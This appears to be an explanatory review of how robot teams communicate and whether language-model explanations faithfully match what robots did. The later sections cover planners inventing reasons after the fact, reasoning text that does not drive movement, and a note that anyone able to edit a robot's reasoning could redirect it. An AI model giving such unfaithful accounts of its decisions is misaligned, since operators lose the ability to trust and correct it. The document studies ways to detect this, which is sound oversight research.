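| Any numbers, at every step | 99.7% | 3 |
| Prototypes, at every step | 95.9% | 41 |
| Prototypes, 50% budget | 94.7% | 53 |
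| Prototypes, 30% budget | 93.1% | 69 |

The paper describes the loss of performance as minimal or nil, which is fair for the easy version, where prototypes matched the unrestricted messages at 99.3 percent and a 30 percent budget still gave 98.3 percent. In the medium version, however, prototypes made failures about 14 times as common and the tightest budget made them 23 times as common, so whether the loss is minimal there depends on how serious a failure is.

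The prototypes were partly readable. In a second task, a parent searches a 9 × 9 grid for a lost child. The agents used only nine prototypes, each for a different patch of the grid, and prototypes close together as vectors usually referred to nearby patches. The meanings were less clear at the junction, where one prototype could stand for positions in several lanes and a car sent the same prototype whether it was about to drive on or brake. Someone who decoded the message would learn roughly where the car was but not what it would do next.

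### Can people learn the code?

In Karten and colleagues' first experiment with people, each participant worked with a trained agent on the lost-child task, playing the parent for 20 trials and the child for 20. The child sends one numbered symbol to show where it is, and the parent has up to 20 steps to find it. Nobody told the participants what the symbols meant. The researchers recruited 106 people online and kept 76 after removing those who did not finish or failed an attention check.

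Teams with prototypes took an average of 12.74 steps per trial, significantly fewer than the 13.64 taken by teams with one-hot symbols. The difference came mainly from trials in which the person was the child and sent the message (13.09 steps against 14.54). It was not significant when the person was the parent and had to interpret the agent's message. A rescue operator would mostly be reading messages, so the experiment provides little evidence that prototypes would help in that role.

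The screen layout may explain much of the benefit, because it placed symbols with similar meanings near each other in the prototype version but scrambled them in the one-hot version. If someone knew what each symbol meant, a designer could arrange the buttons by meaning without training any prototypes.

People responded faster with practice. When they played the child, the correlation between trial number and reaction time was −0.24 with prototypes and −0.08 with one-hot symbols, so they sped up more consistently with prototypes. The researchers did not directly observe the teams needing fewer steps in later trials.

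In the second experiment, 126 people each drove one car through the junction among cars controlled by agents:

| How often the agents sent messages | Successful crossings | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 74.6% | 1.12 s |
| 50% budget | 80.1% | 0.98 s |
| 30% budget | 79.1% | 1.16 s |

Tighter message budgets slightly reduced success when only agents were driving, but people did better with fewer messages. An engineer who tuned the budget on agents alone would probably set it too high for a mixed team.

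The researchers measured workload by reaction time and did not report a questionnaire. By that measure, the 50 percent budget was easiest, and the 30 percent budget was no easier than constant messages. Quick reactions can also come from carelessness, though the higher success rate makes that less likely here. The statistical tests appear to treat all 2,408 trials as independent, although each person contributed about 20, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

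In this experiment, a program translated the messages into warning triangles on a map, which marked where other cars might be. The experiment therefore also did not test whether people could read prototypes. Its results are evidence about how often to send messages once someone has decoded them.

### Tying messages to language during training

The second remedy gives the training program a reason to prefer meanings that people know. LangGround, the method that Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, introduced, starts with agents that run on language models. They work on the team's task and discuss it in sentences, and their messages become examples for the agents in training. A language program can turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with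 similar meanings. In outline, training then minimises this sum:

loss = task loss + weight × distance between the message and the embedding of a suitable sentence

The agents still send numbers, but the second term pulls the numbers for "casualty to the east" towards the embedding of that sentence. A translation module can then convert the numbers into the sentence for people to read.

Li and colleagues report that the learned messages also work with teammates and in situations that are new to the agents. An operator who joins a trained team would be a new teammate, but would also have to understand the translated messages and act on them correctly.

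Toquebiau and colleagues went further and made their agents send words. Their method, LAMARL, trains each agent on four losses at once:

total loss = a × action loss + b × value loss + c × captioning loss + d × matching loss

- The action loss falls as the agent chooses actions that earn more reward.
- The value loss falls as it predicts future reward more accurately.
- The captioning loss falls as its words match a correct description of what it observes.
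- The matching loss falls as its networks give similar numbers to an observation and its own description, and different numbers to pairs that do not belong together.

The weights a to d change during training so that all four parts improve at a similar rate. For each description, the captioning loss is the sum of −ln(p) over its words, where p is the probability the agent gives the correct next word. If G1 gives "casualty" 50 percent and then "north" 80 percent, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91. The loss would be 0 if G1 gave both words 100 percent.

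A program with hand-written rules generates the correct descriptions. In a hunting game, for example, it labels the position of the prey that an agent sees as the north, south, east, west or centre of the arena. The language therefore contains only what the designers considered important, like the predicates that programmers choose for log summaries.

In five simulated tasks with no human participants, LAMARL reached a higher final reward than every emergent code, including codes trained with the researchers' own version of LangGround. Its messages averaged 1.19 words, while the emergent codes used two or four decimal numbers. The advantage was smallest in a task where two agents had to find and stand on landmarks of the same colour. LAMARL learned slowly at first in that task, and an ordinary emergent code did almost as well. Teams that mixed LAMARL agents from different runs performed only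 moderately worse, probably because the agents had all learned the same words.

### Acting on an operator's own words

An operator in a hurry will not keep to a vocabulary of five directions. One solution is to translate unrestricted language into a form that trained agents can use. In a paper on "semantic encoders", Srikanth and colleagues do this with an encoder that turns a person's message into a small vector, which the agents receive as another input (in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026).

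*Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (Ravanbakhsh and Moradi, 2026) tested free-form instructions with two simulated drones and two ground robots. An instruction might ask the team to prioritize victims near a collapsed factory and avoid a chemical spill. A language model extracts the hazards and priorities and adds them to a record that all the robots share. A high-level controller uses this record to choose strategies, such as searching for victims, and each robot carries them out using routines it has learned.

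The team rescued 88 to 92 percent of victims across five scenarios, compared with 65 to 70 percent for a similar team without language. But instructions can include the locations of victims and hazards, which the other team did not get, so some of the gain may come from this extra information rather than from how well the robots use language.

The figures for corrections matter more to an operator. When someone changed the instructions during a mission, the team adjusted its strategy within a few steps in 70 to 72 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent without language. The paper's summary table calls this adaptation "Immediate", but in more than a quarter of cases the team did not adjust that quickly. An operator who has just told the robots to keep out of a stairwell needs to know whether they have adapted. The robots could repeat back the hazard and priority they extracted, so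 the operator could correct a misunderstanding before the team moves.

The experiments took place in a two-dimensional simulation, and the paper does not report how many people gave instructions or how those people worded them. Ravanbakhsh and Moradi acknowledge that language models can misinterpret ambiguous instructions and that the system needs confidence estimates and a fallback.

### Decoding messages afterwards

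The third remedy leaves training alone and looks for patterns in the finished code. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, automated much of this work. Suppose G1 sends three-symbol messages, and an engineer has logged them along with what G1 saw:

| What G1 saw | Message |
|---|---|
| Casualty, corridor clear | 7-4-2 |
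| Casualty, corridor blocked | 7-4-9 |
| No casualty, corridor clear | 7-1-2 |
| No casualty, corridor blocked | 7-1-9 |

ASRD would work through the log like this:

1. It groups the messages by one property, such as whether there was a casualty.
2. In each group, it finds the positions where the symbol never changes. With a casualty, these are the 7 in first place and the 4 in second.
3. If several positions change together from group to group, it records them as a combination.
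4. It discards positions that are the same in every group. The 7 is always there, so it carries no information.

This leaves the rule that a second symbol of 4 goes with a casualty and a second symbol of 1 goes with none. Grouping by the state of the corridor gives a similar rule for the third symbol.

Vanderplaetse and colleagues tested ASRD on the game in which a speaker describes a picture for a listener to find. In one set of pictures, each contained two shapes, such as a filled square above an empty circle. The speakers sent ten symbols, but seven never changed. ASRD recovered rules for the other three:

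| Picture | The three symbols that vary |
|---|---|
| Two empty circles | 12, any, any |
| Empty squares or crosses | 12, 10, any |
| Two filled squares | any, any, 10 |
| Two filled circles | any, 10, 10 |
| Two different filled shapes | 10, 10, 10 |

ASRD also showed that no symbol indicated how the shapes were arranged, which would be useful to know before relying on the code. But the rules run from picture to message, and an operator who has only the message cannot always work backwards to what the robot saw. For example, the message 10, 10, 10 fits its own pattern and also the patterns for two filled squares and two filled circles.

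In these tests, ASRD produced its neatest rules for this code, which was also the language that worked worst. Listeners who used it found the right picture only 23.5 percent of the time, and the best result on these pictures was 36 percent. With photographs of people, animals and round objects, listeners were right about 95 percent of the time, but similar photographs did not get similar messages. One speaker needed a combination of seven symbols to express "skateboarding", and no part of it had a meaning of its own. The researchers acknowledge that ASRD may struggle with such codes.

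For the shape pictures, the researchers also dropped any message that made up less than 15 percent of a speaker's messages for the same combination. This removes noise, but on a robot it could also remove a rare and important message, such as a warning about a gas leak.

### Does readability cost performance?

Karten and colleagues' junction results suggest that making messages readable reduces performance, and LAMARL's results suggest the opposite. This may be because Karten and colleagues restricted the messages without giving the agents anything extra to learn from, whereas LAMARL's agents had correct descriptions of their observations throughout training. Agents with a purely emergent code never saw these descriptions. Toquebiau and colleagues found that this training improved performance even in agents that sent no messages. Part of LAMARL's advantage therefore comes from learning to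 describe the world, and would not appear if an engineer only replaced numbers with words.

A readable code can also help because it leaves out some information. In the same experiments, agents that sent their raw observations did worse than agents that sent words, even though the observations contained more information. The receiving agents had to learn which parts mattered.

The strongest argument against agents using human language with each other comes from Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, which concerns agents that run on language models. Such an agent represents its situation as a long list of numbers, and many different lists lead to the same sentence. G1 might distinguish rubble it could push aside from a beam it could not move, but report both as "corridor blocked". G2 then builds its own picture from those words and passes on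 a sentence based on that picture. Zhou and colleagues argue that the resulting errors add up over many exchanges and that better prompts cannot remove them, because information is lost whenever an agent turns its state into words.

Words lose some of the information in G1's network, but G2 needs only what would change its next action. If G2 can push rubble aside, "corridor blocked" is a bad message, but G1 can fix it by sending "corridor blocked by loose rubble" instead. Robots can also look at the corridor themselves, which stops some errors from spreading. Zhou and colleagues' argument is stronger for agents that know the world only through each other's messages. It is also theoretical, and they support it with failures reported by others, not a direct comparison between language and another code.

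Short, structured messages may keep most of the efficiency of learned messages and most of the readability of ordinary language. In *What Should Agents Say?*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) had language-model agents replace free text with compact records of actions and their results. The agents did as well or better with far fewer tokens, the pieces of text that such models process. In *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat performance, efficiency and readability as conflicting goals. Their agents learn a small set of compressed symbols, and training also uses examples from a language model to align those symbols with human concepts.

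Robots can also use one code among themselves and another for people. Zhou and colleagues accept that human oversight needs language, and ask how to keep it for that purpose while machines exchange something more precise. In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026), trained agents send each other coded messages, and a program translates these into a plain-language report for a teammate that runs on a language model. The same report could go to a human operator, but the robots would not be using the words themselves, so the operator would depend on the translation being faithful.

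### Changing a message to find out what it means

A robot can send an accurate English phrase that its teammate has learned to interpret differently. Suppose that in training G1 usually sent "casualty east" just before driving east itself. G2 may have learned to respond by searching the west. The captioning loss makes G1's description accurate, but G2 learns its response from the reward, so an operator who reads "casualty east" and expects G2 to go and help will be wrong.

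Toquebiau and colleagues tested responses by inserting messages by hand. They put trained agents in an empty arena, told them that there was prey in the north, south, east or west, and compared their choices with those they made when they received no message. The change can be written as:

change = probability of an action with the message / probability without it − 1

If G2 drives east 25 percent of the time without a message and 60 percent of the time after "casualty east", the increase is 140 percent (0.60 / 0.25 − 1 = 1.4). If it drove east less often after the message, the engineer would have found the other meaning.

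The agents mostly moved in the direction the message named. The effect of "west" was less clear because these agents already tended to go left. The probability of an action that a robot already chooses 70 percent of the time can rise by at most 43 percent, so engineers should also look at the original probabilities. The test covered agents from only one team, in an arena with nothing else to react to.

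Similar tests can check the other remedies. If ASRD produces the rule that 4 means a casualty, an engineer can send G2 the message 7-1-2 instead of 7-4-2 and see whether G2 still comes. The rule needs testing because it is only a correlation. If every casualty in the log was in a dark room, 4 might mean "dark". To check that, the engineer would show G1 a casualty in a bright room and see which symbol G1 sends.

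With LangGround, two slightly different vectors might both translate as "casualty east", while G2 uses the difference between them to determine how badly the person is hurt. To check for this, the engineer can replace each vector with the exact embedding of its translation. If the team then performs worse, G2 may have been using information that the operator never saw, or it may handle unfamiliar vectors poorly.

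Silence should be tested too, because under a tight budget G2 may learn that no message from G1 means the corridor is clear. A log of sent messages would not show this, but blocking one of G1's warnings in simulation would show whether G2 drives on as if the corridor were clear. A broken radio would block warnings in the same way on a real mission.

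## Do explanations written by language models match what the robot did?

A language model can write paragraphs about what G1 did and answer any question the operator types. Its answers nearly always read well, so good writing doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

How an engineer can check the text depends on the language model's job. It may only put a record of the decision into words, or it may choose the plan and explain it as well. In a third arrangement, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, writes reasoning text before it acts. The table follows G1's return to base through all three:

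| Job of the language model | What it might write | What an engineer can check it against | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a record into words | "My battery was low and the corridor was unsafe." | The log | It adds a fact or omits a cause |
| Chooses the plan and explains it | "I had to recharge to finish the search." | The planner's input, and reruns with a different input | It invents the reason afterwards |
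| Writes reasoning before moving | "Battery low, no casualty. Turn round." | The camera image, the movement, and reruns with edited text | The movement doesn't depend on the text |

### Putting a record into words

Suppose G1 runs on BDI plans and its log gives five reasons for the return: the goal of keeping enough charge, three conditions (low battery, no casualty in view, clear route) and a preference for recharging over searching. The language model writes, "I returned to keep enough charge, because my battery was low, no casualty was in view and the corridor was unsafe." An engineer can split this into claims and count two kinds of error:

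- added facts = claims with no support in the log / all claims = 1 / 4 = 25 percent
- omitted causes = logged reasons missing from the text / all logged reasons = 2 / 5 = 40 percent

The language model made up the unsafe corridor. It also left out the clear route, which does little harm, and the preference, which hides the robot's decision to skip the room. An engineer should therefore judge how serious an omission is by what the operator asked.

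Both counts would miss some errors. If the log also contains a brightness reading, the language model could write "I returned because the corridor was dark". The corridor was dark, but the BDI program never used that fact. The engineer therefore has to check both that each stated reason is true and that the program used it.

Some systems give the language model too little information to explain correctly why the robot acted as it did. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a taxi whose manoeuvres come from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A language model receives the passenger's latest request, a short description of the manoeuvre and a summary of the surroundings, such as the colour of the next traffic light. It uses these to decide whether the taxi should explain itself. None of these inputs show why the policy chose the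 manoeuvre.

The language model's instructions allow an explanation only if the manoeuvre clearly conflicts with the request "for a clear safety reason". If the policy brakes because of a fault, there is no safety reason, so the taxi would probably give no explanation when the passenger is most puzzled.

The assistive robot in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) uses camera images and its predicted path to explain its motion. These explanations can help a person anticipate where the robot will go. But an image of a chair beside a curved path doesn't establish that the robot turned to avoid the chair.

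### When the planner explains its own plan

A language model can also do the planning, with a program describing G1's situation in words and the model replying with the next action. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) gives SayCan as an early example. In SayCan, a language model suggests suitable actions, and the system then selects from a list of skills the robot has already learned. If the operator later asks the language model why G1 didn't push the rubble aside, it may give a reason about the mission, even though the actual reason was that G1 had never learned to push rubble.

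Even when the language model makes the whole decision, its later answer is a new piece of writing. It can reread the situation and the plan and produce a reason that fits both, whether or not that reason affected the choice. An engineer can test the reason by rerunning the planner with one fact changed. Because language models can give different answers to the same input, one rerun is not enough. Suppose 20 runs of each version gave these results:

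| Situation given to the planner | Runs in which it chose to return |
|---|---|
| Low battery, dark corridor | 18 |
| Full battery, dark corridor | 17 |
| Low battery, bright corridor | 4 |

Charging the battery barely changed the planner's decision, while lighting the corridor nearly always reversed it. If the planner explained its choice by the low battery, these results would be strong evidence against that explanation.

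Operators can also ask for the plan before G1 moves. Hunt and colleagues describe a system that generates a picture of the finished task, so a person can spot a misunderstanding at the start and have more time to step in. A stated plan is easier to check than a stated reason, because the operator only has to see whether G1 carries it out.

### Reasoning text in current robot models

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, made written reasoning a prominent feature of a commercial robot model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced whole-body control and teamwork in July, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented a more capable vision-language-action model in November.

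Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the July release uses a reasoning model, ER 2, to plan tasks and communicate with people, and a separate model to move the robot. An explanation from ER 2 could therefore describe the plan correctly but miss why the robot's arm swerved. ER 2's estimates of progress can also be wrong. When it had to place a task's progress in one of five bands, from 0–20 to 80–100 percent, it chose the right band 57.4 percent of the time. Chance would give about 20 percent if the bands were equally common, but a report such as "The room is nearly done" could still be wrong.

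The reasoning text of other robot models is often wrong about the scene. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used another AI model, Claude Opus 5, to judge whether such texts described the scene correctly and proposed suitable behaviour. Claude marked as wrong 24 percent of 730 texts from the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 and 43 percent of texts from DeepThinkVLA, which controls a simulated robot arm. In one scene, the driving model reported a stopped vehicle in its lane when there was none, and missed a stop sign. One DeepThinkVLA text described the arm as holding a moka pot when its gripper was empty.

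These rates depend on which AI model judges the texts. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, marked 32 percent of driving texts as wrong in a random sample of 100 scenes. Both judges could also miss the same errors as the models that wrote the texts.

A robot that must decide quickly has time to write only a short explanation. The driving planner in *RAD-LAD* (2026) takes 43 milliseconds per decision without giving reasons and 102 milliseconds when it writes ten tokens of text. That is fast enough to drive, but nobody can read ten reasons a second. Someone would have to select or summarise them for the operator, and a summary can omit causes too.

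### Consistent text can still be unfaithful

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, separate reasoning that improves a robot's performance from reasoning that reflects how it chose its action. They divide a driving model's text into a description of the scene, a reason and a decision, and then make five comparisons:

1. Does the description match the camera image?
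2. Does the reason follow from the description?
3. Does the decision follow from the reason?
4. Does the movement carry out the decision?
5. Does the movement also fit the reason?

Each check scores 1 or 0, and multiplying the scores gives the consistency of the whole text, so one failure makes it 0. Foutter and colleagues prove that faithful text would pass every check if the checks were perfect. But text that passes every check may still be unfaithful, because a model can write consistent text and compute its movement without using it. For example, if G1's battery is low and it writes "Battery low, so return to base" before driving home, the text passes all five checks even if G1 turned back because of the dark corridor.

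They also used 200 samples to compare the Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The later version often planned a better path even when its reasoning was no better or was worse. Studies of text-only models have also found written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

Training can directly reward consistency between a model's explanations and its actions. Foutter and colleagues built a program to score this consistency and used the score as a reward. This raised their measure of faithfulness by 4 and 18 percent over two other training methods, but the result is weak evidence of faithfulness because the reward and the measure assess much the same thing. A more convincing test used artificially edited images of rare situations. If a model changes lanes because of a fallen tree,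 for example, it should stay in its lane when the tree is removed from the image. The trained model was 1.6 times as responsive to the edits as a leading model.

### Editing the text and watching the robot

The most direct test of whether text affects a movement is to change the text. The engineer keeps the camera image and the instruction the same, replaces the robot's reasoning, and measures:

effect = chance of an action with the edited text − chance of it with the original text

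Suppose G1 writes "Battery low, return to base", and the engineer changes this to "Battery fine, enter the room". If G1 enters the room in 2 of 20 runs with the original text and 17 of 20 with the edited text, the effect is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. If it returns to base almost every time with either text, the reasoning has little influence on that decision. The engineer should also try gibberish and no text, to check whether the edited text shifts G1 towards the action it describes or just disturbs the movement, as any odd input might.

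Alpamayo 1.5's explanations matched its driving in Karnik and colleagues' tests. In one scene, it planned to drive on because the light for traffic going straight was green, although it was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When given a corrected explanation, it slowed towards a stop.

A larger test used a program that predicts from a text's first words whether it will be correct, and steers the model towards better words if not. The driving model stayed the same. The share of correct texts rose from 76 to 90 percent. In 300 difficult simulated clips, statements about braking more than doubled, the total loss of speed after them nearly tripled, and collisions fell from 46 to 32.

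That fall is statistically significant, but the benefit is less clear across all 888 clips, where collisions fell only from 144 to 136. Collisions on the other 588 clips must therefore have risen by about six. The researchers picked the difficult clips by how far the original model had strayed from the recorded route. If some of that straying was due to chance, any second attempt would tend to look better on those clips. The steering also made each step take about 81 percent longer.

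The robot arm responded differently. Better text left its success rate almost unchanged, at 78.3 percent of 1,509 attempts instead of 78.9. The researchers then replaced the text outright in 100 attempts:

| Text given to the arm | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Its own, with the action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences was significant, though the test could have missed effects of up to about 10 percentage points. Editing the text changed between 19 and 27 percent of the gripper commands, so the text had some influence, but the changes had no clear relation to what the text named. When the arm's own text included an intention to grasp or release something, the fingers moved that way in 9 percent of cases, moved the opposite way in 15 percent, and hardly moved in 76 percent. Some of the cases with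 little movement may not be mismatches, since the text may have described a later action.

### The same arm in another test

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested DeepThinkVLA too and found a large effect. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, in the reasoning text or in both, so that "stove" might become "cream cheese box". Each version had 600 simulated attempts:

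| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success compared with unaltered runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong object | 21 points lower |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 86 points lower |
| Wrong object | Written from the correct instruction | 38 points lower |

Correct reasoning recovered 48 of the 86 points lost to a wrong instruction, and performance improved on all ten tasks, so the arm must have been using the reasoning text.

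The two results are probably compatible. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks in which the arm could learn its goal only from language, and when the instruction was wrong, the right goal appeared only in the reasoning. In Karnik and colleagues' test, the arm always had a correct instruction and could ignore its reasoning. Trinh and colleagues also changed which object the text named, whereas most of Karnik and colleagues' edits changed details such as whether the arm was holding something. Evidence that a robot uses one part of its text therefore doesn't show that it uses the rest.

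Models also differ. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of another arm, GraspVLA, in which the reasoning and the instruction named different tasks. The arm completed the task in its reasoning 94 percent of the time and never completed the one in its instruction. They also cite earlier work in which a person's corrections to a robot's reasoning raised success on its hardest tasks from 32 to 80 percent. An operator could redirect such a robot by changing its text, but so could anyone else with access to it. *GridDriver* (2026) reports that changes in language influenced the planning of a driving model that produces a path and an explanation together, but that consistent reasoning remained difficult.

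Engineers can also make the robot follow its text. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a written plan and the result of the robot's movements the "Embodied Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Gap". Karnik and colleagues describe its remedy as keeping the written plan fixed and selecting, from several possible actions, one that follows it. The operator can then rely more on the text to predict what the robot will do, though this does not explain why the model wrote that plan.

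A robot's explanation can pass the editing test and still be false. Suppose the dark corridor makes G1 write "Battery low, return to base", and those words then make it turn round. Editing the words would change the movement, even though the battery level had no effect on it. To detect this, the engineer also has to change the battery level and the lighting, and see which changes the text.

### A car that decides through named concepts

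Another approach makes the robot decide using concepts that people know. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., *Nature*, September 2026) describes CW-Net, a system from MIT researchers and Motional, which develops self-driving cars. Tomov (2026) summarises the work for Motional in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*. CW-Net translates the internal workings of a neural network into concepts such as "Close to Cyclist". The last stage of the planner chooses its action using only these concepts, so the displayed concepts are the ones that determined the decision.

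On one test drive, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers had removed it. The display had reported a stopped vehicle ahead, but there was none. On another drive, the car stopped for a cyclist, but CW-Net showed that the experimental planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. A backup safety system had stopped the car. The operator became more careful around cyclists, and later analysis supported that caution.

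Zewe (2026) reports in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that the explanations helped safety drivers predict the car's behaviour on a private track. A larger simulation study of non-experts had similar results. Tomov says driving performance fell by less than 1 percent in benchmark tests. The track study is some of the best evidence in the field because it includes a real vehicle and a person who has to decide how far to rely on it.

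The researchers could tell from CW-Net's "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" message which concept stopped the car, but not why the network detected a vehicle that wasn't there. The display also can't show a concept that the engineers left out, just as a rule can't use a missing predicate.

### Robots that talk to each other

In RoCo (2023), each robot arm had its own language model, and the models exchanged messages in English to divide a task. Software then checked the plan for problems such as collisions and sent any errors back to the models for another round of messages. Newer systems can coordinate through one model instead. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) lists collaboration between several robots among the model's main advances. Digital Trends compares the model to a project manager who breaks instructions down and keeps track of the work (*Google’s new AI gives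 robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities*).

People can benefit a lot from listening to robots talk to each other. If G1 tells G2 that its battery is low and asks G2 to search room 12, the operator learns without asking that the room is unsearched, and can object before G2 sets off. Hunt and colleagues add that a shared language would let a person replace any robot in the team, since the other robots could keep sending the same messages.

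But the robots' conversation is a faithful explanation only if it determines what they do. G2 may agree to search room 12 and then drive past it because a separate movement model controls its wheels. The operator would usually save time by reading only the outcome, such as "G2 will search room 12 after delivering the jack", and opening the discussion if something goes wrong. If one model directs the whole team, there may be no discussion, and the operator then depends on that model's own account, which must be checked with the same reruns as any other planner's.

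### Keeping a symbolic plan as the record

Engineers can limit the language model's freedom by keeping a symbolic plan as the official record and using the model only for wording. For G1, this could work as follows:

1. The language model turns the operator's question into one that the explanation program can answer, such as "Why return instead of searching room 12?"
2. The program retrieves the reasons from the log.
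3. The language model puts them into a sentence.
4. A checker compares each claim, and each "because", with the retrieved reasons. If anything doesn't match, G1 sends a fixed template instead.

The main advantage is that an investigator can still consult the record if the sentence is wrong. A badly worded answer also can't change what G1 did. The third step adds fairly little, because templates like Hayes and Shah's already produce readable sentences. The first step is more valuable because it lets operators ask questions that fit no template, but it also brings a new risk of giving a true answer to the wrong question. For example, if the operator types "Why did you skip it?", the model may interpret "it" as the stairwell when the operator meant something else. G1 should therefore display the question it answered beside the answer.

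A stronger objection is that the record may not contain the real reason for what the robot did. Like a goal tree, a symbolic plan can't explain choices or movements that come from a learned model. If a symbolic planner made every decision, that would solve this problem, but G1 would lose the flexibility that makes learned models attractive.

The proposal is therefore most convincing for decisions that a symbolic planner actually makes, such as which room to search next and when to recharge. For other decisions, G1 needs to be able to report that it has no recorded reason. It could say, "The movement model turned me round at 14:02. No reason was recorded. A camera image is attached." This is a poor explanation, but the operator can look at the image and see that the corridor was dark.
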